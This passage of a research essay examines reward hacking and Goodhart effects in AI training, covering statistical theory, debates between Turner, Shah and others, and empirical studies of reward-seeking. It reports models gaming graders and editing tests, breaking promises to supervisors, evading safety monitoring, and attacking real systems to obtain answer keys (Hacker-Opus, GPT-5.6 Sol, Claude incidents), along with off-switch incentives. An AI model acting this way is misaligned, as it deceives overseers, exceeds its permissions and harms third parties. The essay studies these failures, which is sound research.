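Shrinkage can change which answer the designer should choose when some scores are noisier than others, though halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 1, so the designer should choose the answer that scored 3. A reward model probably makes larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of answer, and a designer who knew how much larger could shrink those scores more.

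The remedy depends on an accurate prior. If the designer thinks the true values have a variance of 4 when it is 1, they multiply scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the best of 100 answers still falls about 1.1 short of its adjusted score. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a paper on online experiments, warns that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when the winners have already been selected.

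### Errors with heavy tails

The example with normal distributions looks just as reassuring for training under a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes proxy reward at a KL divergence of K from the reference policy gains 2√K in proxy reward and √K in true reward, so true reward never declines as K grows.

This depends on the tails of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with many financial losses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

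To build such a policy, pick a very high reward t, and raise the probability of exceeding it from its original value p(t) to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( c / (t·p(t)) ).

With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t increases.

Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. Making them occur once in a hundred answers adds about 15 to the average error, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average error also rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Nearly all of the policy's answers are unchanged, so the true reward barely changes if it is not also heavy-tailed. With normal errors of variance 1, adding 15 to the average error would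 require a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

"Catastrophic" may be too strong a word for this, since the policy ends up about as good as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues also don't claim that training would find such a policy. They prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If these errors are independent of a true reward that has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

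They then looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with the models, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it for 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

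These measurements suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for reward models of that kind. They are weaker evidence about the models' errors, because Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores and had no true rewards to compare those scores with. Their search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are independent of quality, choosing answers that score above a threshold never lowers average quality, even when the errors have heavy tails, because a better answer is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one.

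Such dependence is easy to find. If the hidden tests in *SpecBench* count as the true value, the visible tests overestimated the lookup-table compiler by 97 points and the genuine compiler by only 10. Heavy tails did not cause this difference, since no score could exceed 100%.

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, both the true values and the errors have light tails. True values are normal with variance 1. The proxy is exactly right for answers with values above 1 or below −1, but it adds an unbiased normal error with standard deviation 2 to the mediocre answers in between. As the threshold for selection rises, mediocre answers with large positive errors increasingly outnumber the excellent ones. Selecting scores above 1 gives an average true value of about 0.74, while selecting scores above 4 gives only 0.32. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The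 limit is 1, because better answers are more likely to pass even among the mediocre ones, but the average never exceeds 1. True reward can therefore rise and then fall because the noise is unevenly distributed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and sort the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as the threshold rises:

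| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, which approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

They prove that the effect is benign if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, whatever the correlation between them. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high threshold m, the average goal among the selected options is about

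m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, which is positive whenever a is larger than b. So in the jointly normal case, any proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal stays useful. Among the highest scores, the proxy barely predicts which option is better, but the selected group as a whole keeps improving.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example combines a heavy-tailed error with a dependence that puts the largest errors on the worst options. The goal averages 1 without selection, but in one version, selecting scores above 20 lowers the average to about 0.0025. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had linked the damage to long tails in the error. In this example, however, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm selection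 does.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the pattern with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies.

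With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

The constant α governs the early gain, and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. If β were zero, the gold score would rise in proportion to d, as the true reward does in the normal example under a KL penalty. The researchers attribute the early shortfall to ordinary noise and most of the later decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

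Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More labels also helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked, or the gap between proxy and gold scores. This counts against the idea that a more capable policy automatically exploits its grader more, though the comparison covers just two sizes of a very old model.

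The same kind of curve appears when the policy has no separate reward model to probe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward.

Newer work has concentrated on predicting the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of labels can support. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If every answer is a candidate for every prompt, then M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K allow a gain of no more than

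σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2M)) ).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2·log 2M) above average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that maximum by only 37%. The formula also implies that the designer should let the budget K grow only with the logarithm of M, since a larger budget would let the policy exploit errors that the labels can't correct.

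Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% after random noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. They conclude that reward optimization resembles using noisy comparisons to pick from a list of draws from a normal distribution. However, in all their experiments they selected or reweighted answers that a fixed reference policy had already written.

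### What the statistical view recommends

If selection magnifies errors, the obvious remedy is to make the errors smaller. Better labels and larger reward models do this. Averaging the scores of several reward models can also do it, because independent errors partly cancel. In the normal example, averaging four independent reward models raises the true value of the top-scoring answer out of 100 from 1.77 to 2.24. If half of each model's error variance comes from an error that all four share, the value rises only to 1.97, and adding more models with the same shared error cannot raise it above 2.05.

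*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed ensembles partly because larger reward models aren't always available. Results since then have been mixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) combined reward models from successive rounds of training. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores gave no significant improvement over using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to the best method, which was to train one reward model on the labels from every round.

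A designer can also select less, by stopping training early or choosing from fewer answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, even though the penalty is mathematically equivalent to an opponent with a limited budget. But in the independent normal example, a designer who stops at 10 answers instead of 1,000 gives up more than half of the available true value. Stopping early makes sense only if the true reward would otherwise fall, so the designer needs some evidence about where it peaks.

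*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the n at which further best-of-n selection stops helping. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, the latter perhaps from a judge too expensive for regular use, and calculates n from an estimate of how true reward varies with an answer's rank on the proxy. HedgeTune can also set the strength of a softer rule that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, the softer rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

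The paper presents reward hacking as inevitable for such methods, but its own theorem allows the true reward to rise throughout. The theorem also states that any true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. This holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but if quality changes direction several times, the true reward can too, and the algorithm might stop at the wrong peak.

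For gentle optimization, a designer can predict the gain before starting. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use several human ratings of each item to estimate two constants, A and B, in the formula

gain ≈ A√K + B·K,

where K is again the KL divergence. A depends on how strongly the proxy varies with human ratings, so it includes any tendency for errors to fall on good or bad items. B shows whether the gain begins to level off. In the normal example, A = 1 and B = 0. The method predicted gains on new items better than a version that used only A, and better than one based only on how consistent the ratings were. However, Choi and colleagues tested it only up to K = 0.1, and when they actually trained a model, it gained about half as much as the ideal reweighting would have.

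### Errors that move with the policy

Someone who favours the adversary model can accept all these theorems but deny that training meets their assumptions. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates every answer before the grader scores any. In reinforcement learning, each update makes overrated answers more common, and the next update starts from the changed policy. An error too rare to appear in the designer's calibration sample may be typical by the end of training. So the errors depend on the policy and change as training reinforces them.

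On the statistical view, the reward model stays the same during training. Only the answers it scores change, and the designer can collect labels for the new ones. Some evidence suggests that this change need not make reinforcement learning worse than best-of-n selection. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

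"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also predicts the effect of fresh labels. If a designer divides a run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the paper's formula gives an extra gain of β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay the same. Fresh labels reduce the later decline but not the early shortfall from ordinary noise.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated labelling over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. When they kept all the old labels and restarted the policy from its original version each time, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. Improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained. This looks more like an estimate approaching the truth than like the Go experiments,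 in which new attackers kept winning after nine rounds of defence. But the policy had only 410 million parameters, and the gold labels were correct by definition. Human labellers make mistakes, and if a policy has learned to write answers that fool them, labelling more of those answers will repeat the mistake.

Fresh labels also did not repair a policy that had already overoptimized. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round, even with an updated reward model.

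## The case that gaming is a learned habit, and that a good design has no opponent in it

Some policies stayed bad after Wolf and colleagues updated the reward model, which is puzzling if a policy simply follows whatever currently scores well. One explanation is that earlier training gave these policies tendencies that persisted after the scores changed. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has developed this idea into a general objection to treating trained systems as opponents of their graders. In his view, reward shapes what a system tends to do, and the system need not pursue reward at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argues separately that designers should never run a search for exploits against themselves, because he expects a strong enough search to succeed.

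### Reward as a cause of habits

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the policy's parameters θ change after each action according to

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward R sets how far the parameters move, so a high reward strengthens whatever computations produced the action. The policy doesn't have to receive R as an input or represent it anywhere. Turner summarizes this by saying that reward "is not the optimization target".

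Updates of this kind reinforce only what the policy has tried. Suppose an untrained system does nothing useful 90% of the time (reward 0), does the task honestly 10% of the time (reward 1), and finds an exploit once in a billion attempts (reward 100). A planner that compared the three rewards would choose the exploit. In a standard policy with one adjustable parameter per action, the average push towards an action is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. This is 0.09 for doing the task honestly and about 0.0000001 for the exploit. Training would probably end before the exploit occurred. The result would be different if rewards rose steadily as the system's behaviour got closer to the exploit.

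The same reward can also produce different habits. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the far right during training, the agent may learn to head for the coin or just head right, and nobody can tell which until the coin moves.

One of Turner's supporters cites GPT-3 as evidence. Its training pushed very hard to reduce errors in predicting text, yet the model shows no sign of having predictable text as a goal. This supports Turner's view only modestly, because GPT-3's training never rewarded it for making later text easier to predict.

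Turner extends the idea to values, which he describes as many small influences on decisions. Someone who likes candy may grab it on sight, or plan a trip to buy some when hungry. They would still like candy if one of these influences were removed, or if it took a different level of hunger to trigger it. A planner that maximizes a numerical score is more fragile, because one wildly overrated option can determine what it does.

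### Valuing a thing and valuing its evaluation

In a series of essays in 2022, Turner imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school, and who can choose what motivates him. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well, while "evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour.

At first, both boys improve. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves being near him, so the boy works a little less and spends more time around the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child could learn about the same quirk but would have no use for it, because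 scribbling on a blackboard is not hard work.

Turner objects to a system whose main or only aim is a high rating, which he calls a grader-optimizer. He does not object to using a grader to supply rewards in training, or to an agent that rates a few plans and picks the best. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun is using the rating to find fun. A grader-optimizer seeks the rating itself, which turns the optimizer's curse from a modest bias into a deliberate search for the grader's largest errors.

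He doubts that anyone can build a grader to withstand this. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a system of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He argues that judging a plan may usually be easier than producing one, but not when the plan is designed to mislead the judge. Simple goals don't seem to help either. A grader for planting flowers looks as exploitable as one for human values, which suggests to him that the fault lies in the arrangement rather than the goal. These are judgments about very capable systems, and he gives no proof or measurement for them.

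An agent with imperfect values could still fool itself by accident, but Turner thinks a reflective agent would mostly avoid this. Suppose an agent that values diamonds could simulate a superintelligence that would falsely persuade it that some plan yields endless diamonds. The agent would rate the plan very highly if it examined it closely. But it can predict beforehand that examining such plans leads to few real diamonds, so it thinks about something else. A grader-optimizer would go ahead, because it aims for a high rating and can predict that examining the plan would produce one.

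The researcher Wei Dai objected that people are agents of this kind and consider few plans, yet they still invent or join cults and crazy ideologies. An AI system that thought much more might encounter more such ideas. Turner replied that most of these cases involve other people who shape ideas to win converts, though he accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed.

### Where the conflict goes

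Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued that Turner's picture leaves out the programmer. A designer who wants diamonds builds a system that values diamonds as the system understands them. If its concept of a diamond differs from hers, it may find something easy to make that fits only its own concept. She would call this an exploit, even though the system would see it as an ingenious way to make diamonds. Byrnes and Turner later agreed that much of their apparent dispute came from unclear writing. Turner clarified what he meant by a grader-optimizer, but this does not show how a designer could get the system's concept of a diamond to match hers.

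Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asked why the mother would get value-child rather than a boy who values challenging work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner answered that values can be imperfect, since an agent that loses one of its many diamond-related rules will still make diamonds. Shah was worried about a different error. A designer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward the system for showing it to her, and so teach the system to value pictures. Or she might reinforce thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, which lead the system to make diamonds in training but vast amounts of quartz later.

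Turner's best reply is that training requires far less of a grader than planning does. In training, the grader has to score correctly only the episodes that actually happen, and only until the system is smart enough to look after its own values, whereas a grader that a planner maximizes has to score correctly every plan the planner could think of. This is a real advantage, but Zeng and colleagues' audit showed that developers do not reliably meet even the easier requirement. Training on exploitable tasks can reward a policy for using the exploits, so Shah's worry applies to current training whether or not any current system is a grader-optimizer.

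Another defender of Turner's position argued that the designer of a grader-optimizer has to get the system to pursue the grader's verdict and also make the grader impossible to exploit, while the designer of a diamond-valuing agent only has to instil the value. Shah replied that both designers need to judge accurately what the system is doing. A designer who can't do that will reinforce the wrong values, and being able to do it already amounts to having a robust grader. The defender thought the underlying problem was to understand a model's reasons for its decisions, and Shah agreed that understanding those reasons was a leading candidate for how to judge the model's plans.

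By the end, their positions were close. The defender conceded that direct values were not obviously the better aim, but still preferred them because a system that pursues ratings needs outside restraint for as long as it runs. Shah said that if forced to choose, he would take the grader-optimizer, because people do not yet know exactly what they want an AI to value and may prefer one that follows a process they approve of.

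Shah's exchange with Turner stalled over a definition. Turner had sketched a program for a diamond-valuing agent, which repeatedly proposes five changes to its plan and keeps the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds. To Shah, this looked like another search for high output from an evaluator. Turner answered that it also matters which changes the agent proposes. An agent rewarded for diamonds in training would propose ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for high ratings would also propose studying the rater. Shah agreed, but pointed out that safety then depends on the training history, which Turner's argument had largely left out. Shah still had no definition that excluded Turner's program but included the oversight methods Turner wanted to abandon, and Turner admitted that he lacked a precise one.

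If Turner is right about the proposals, nobody can tell from a system's architecture alone whether it will work against its grader, because that depends on what training has reinforced.

### Who searches for the flaws

A separate online discussion was about whether the safety properties of powerful AI need to withstand an adversary. The person who raised the question could see nothing malicious inside the machine trying to break them. One participant answered that the planner acts as the adversary, because a search for highly valued plans will find wrongly valued ones. The participant imagined "liemonds", easily made fakes that the agent's value function counts as diamonds. A competent planner would fill the world with liemonds without any wish to deceive.

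A supporter of Turner's view replied that the agent would ask its planner for diamonds, not for a high output from its own value function. Training would have taught it how people make diamonds and where jewellers sell them, but nothing about liemonds. The sceptic answered that intelligent agents extend their values to new cases. Someone who values saving lives may decide to upload people's minds into a computer simulation, although they encountered nothing like that while those values were forming.

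They agreed about one design. Suppose an agent selects a future h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

where U is its value function, T is a small positive number and the sum runs over all possible futures. Such an agent needs a value function without large errors. If a million good futures each have a value of 10, one worthless future has a mistaken value of 40, and T = 1, the agent is about ten million times as likely to choose the worthless future as all the good ones together.

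The supporter proposed that real agents instead draw a few plans from a learned generator and choose among those. An unrestricted search for the image that a face detector scores highest may produce a meaningless pattern. But if a model trained on photographs generates 10,000 images, the five with the highest scores will probably all be faces. If one generated plan in a billion is an exploit, 10,000 plans have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. A quantilizer offers similar protection by staying close to a trusted distribution. The protection fails if training has already made exploits common. If one plan in a thousand is an exploit, 10,000 plans would contain about ten.

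The two participants never settled the case of actor-critic training. In this method, one network, the critic, estimates how good each situation is, and its estimates train another network, the actor, to choose actions. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, the actor gets extra reinforcement whenever it finds one. The sceptic predicted that an intelligent actor, placed in a new room with a bucket of blue paint, might start painting diamonds. The supporter had argued, in a similar case involving counterfeit money, that an actor has no particular motive to use an exploit that training never reinforced. At the end of the discussion, the sceptic asked why the actor's errors about the critic should happen to cancel the critic's errors about what people want, and nobody answered.

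### The non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky's principle avoids that question by rejecting any design that relies on a harmful search failing. *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped create, states that an advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If a system has an off-switch, its designers should first ask how to make the system want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. Designers who let a system search for a way onto the Internet, and count on it finding none, assume they have thought of everything the search might try. Even if they are right, the search wastes computing power.

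Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches. Designers direct a system when they give it the right goals in some domain, so they don't mind if its searches there succeed. They limit it when they keep it from thinking or acting in domains where they have not yet aligned it. They oppose it when they try to stop a harmful search from succeeding. Opposition is acceptable only as a fallback, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor that is designed not to melt down.

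Yudkowsky therefore agrees with the adversary school that such searches are dangerous, but he considers the design to have failed once such a search is running. Gui's experiment opposed the models' search for answers by removing the answers from the environment, and the search failed. But by Arbital's standard, the fault was in whatever training had produced models that searched.

The principle seems to allow developers to use hacker agents to find flaws in their tests, provided the agents work in isolation, because the developers want those searches to succeed. But it forbids relying on the repaired tests to hold back a policy that is looking for ways around them.

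Arbital acknowledges that how to follow the principle is a major open problem. A robot can't fetch coffee while it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to prevent shutdown. If the designers add a reward for having an off-switch, the robot has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If they give it the goal of having the switch pressed whenever its operators want that, it has a reason to influence what the operators want.

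This problem limits Turner's argument, although he cites the principle in support of it. A robot that values coffee directly has no motive to fool a coffee grader, but it still has a motive to stay switched on. Turner himself says that a powerful value-child with bad values would kill people.

### What the habit view predicts

If gaming is a learned habit, a model should game in situations that resemble those where gaming was rewarded in training, and often work honestly elsewhere, even when an available exploit would raise its score. It might also try to game where it has nothing to gain, as Gui's models did. Rates of gaming should depend more on training history than on ability. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models fits this last prediction, though it is only suggestive.

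Developers should also be able to change the habit by changing what a training episode teaches, even if the grader keeps its flaw. In inoculation prompting, for example, they tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that using it doesn't teach the model to disobey the user. A model that pursued the score itself would instead look for information about each new grader and adapt, using exploits that no earlier training had rewarded. Experiments on reward-seeking test for this behavior.

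The two possibilities can merge, because a model that has earned reward by exploiting thousands of different graders might learn a general habit of working out what the grader checks. It would then behave much like evaluation-child. Turner's account allows for this, since he expects an agent rewarded for raising a grader's output to study the grader. The habit view therefore doesn't rule out models becoming reward-seekers, but it implies that whether they do depends on their training.

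Some gaming involves no habit in the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) extends the idea of reward hacking to cases where developers leave a model's weights alone and optimize its prompts, or select among its outputs. For example, an automated procedure may revise a system's standing instructions and keep the version that scores best. A misleading instruction that gets through can distort a whole class of later answers. However, people can read the instruction, compare it with earlier versions and roll it back, which they can't easily do with a habit stored in the weights. Good values in the model offer limited protection, because the procedure outside it still picks whatever scores highest, as AIDE did when it kept Codex's lookup table.

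## Do gaming models pursue the grader's approval or misread the task?

A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Gaming doesn't reveal a model's goal either, because the model may have misunderstood what people wanted or, as Turner argued, learned a habit without making reward its goal. Researchers have begun to separate these explanations by changing what a model believes about its grader, its instructions or its surroundings, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

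### Opposite beliefs about the grader

The most direct test comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. They wanted to change those beliefs and see how the model behaved.

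Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt does not work well, because capable models tend to recognise a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore instilled a belief about the grader's preferences through further training (fine-tuning) on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that present those preferences as fact.

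One belief on its own would be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So the documents give the grader and a second party opposite preferences. In one version, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer longer loops. The researchers train one copy of the model on this version and another copy on the reverse. They then compare how often each copy writes comprehensions:

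grader gap = (rate when the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops) − (rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users' preferences over the grader's has a negative gap, and one that follows neither has a gap near zero.

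To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

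They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so the model did not simply become more responsive to anything it had read. But the growth was uneven, with mixed results on some of the tasks.

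The same thing happened when the choice involved honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but can finish its work only by using it. After learning that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. After learning that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before it saw the documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, which would make sense if it already assumed that the grader rewarded finished work.

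Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the gpt-oss-120b version, compared with 33 in the original model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned a broader tendency to do what the grader wants.

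The other model, based on Kimi K2.5, had also learned to edit the tests, but its gap rose only from 2 points to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post, notes that a model can game out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. The Kimi model may be closer to that description. But its gap may also have risen less because the documents were about OpenAI and its grader, and the model came from another developer.

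Evidence from inside models suggests that they can also take the grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. However, a model can predict what a grader will accept without exploiting it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that instruction tuning appeared to improve models' understanding of what an evaluator accepts, while safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it.

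The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they may not describe the released model. The definition of reward-seeking covers both models that treat approval as an end in itself and models that seek it to protect a further aim, such as avoiding modification. Only models with a further aim would be the designer's opponents in the full sense, and researchers cannot use the grader gap to distinguish the two kinds.

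### Misconduct for the sake of a score

Anthropic researchers looked for other aims in a model that clearly sought reward. In 2026, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run in which the developer made little effort to prevent gaming.

The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to game during training, and it went on to more serious misconduct. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building biological weapons. It also tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. The checkpoint used to start this training never carried out an unauthorised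 attack.

Instructions and warnings did not reliably stop Hacker-Opus. In one simulation, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and was not permitted to attack anything outside the exercise. It attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking a real company and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the company's site appeared real and then attacked it. A model may call a target real without fully believing it, but a simple misreading of the task does not easily explain this behaviour.

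Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. When it faced no clear grader, or had no way to score well by misbehaving, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage, or reward-seeking beyond the current episode (the single attempt at a task that training scores).

This makes Hacker-Opus an opponent of its grader within an episode, and a danger to anyone whose systems block it from a high score. But it showed no wish to survive, gain influence or spoil its designer's other work, so it is not an opponent of its designer in general. A designer defending against such a model could reasonably assume that it will attack a grader, while still trusting it with some work that nobody scores.

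It is uncertain how far to trust a model that seeks approval, because its good behaviour is weaker evidence than its bad behaviour. It may behave well in an alignment test because it guesses that the test rewards good behaviour. The researchers found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that Hacker-Opus was misaligned.

### Cheating by other frontier models

Models that nobody deliberately trained in exploitable environments also break rules to get better results. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

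Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. METR was measuring ability, not motive, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

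If models cheat because they misunderstand their instructions, clearer instructions should help. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR experiment that tested this. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 70% when it added "Please do not reward hack". It rose to 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the designer had probably intended. At least in that setting, ignorance of the designer's wishes was not the main reason models cheated.

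*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), leaves more room for the possibility that models misread the task. AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and rules, then used another model to look for violations. Every model it checked attempted to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

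When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. But a model that seeks approval would also have a reason to describe its conduct favourably. The models' reasoning during the tasks doesn't settle the question either. They often didn't discuss the cheating, but in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

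### When a model misreads the evidence in its own favour

Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but an error in the setup had left them connected. Anthropic at first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that the models' written reasoning did not justify such a strong claim.

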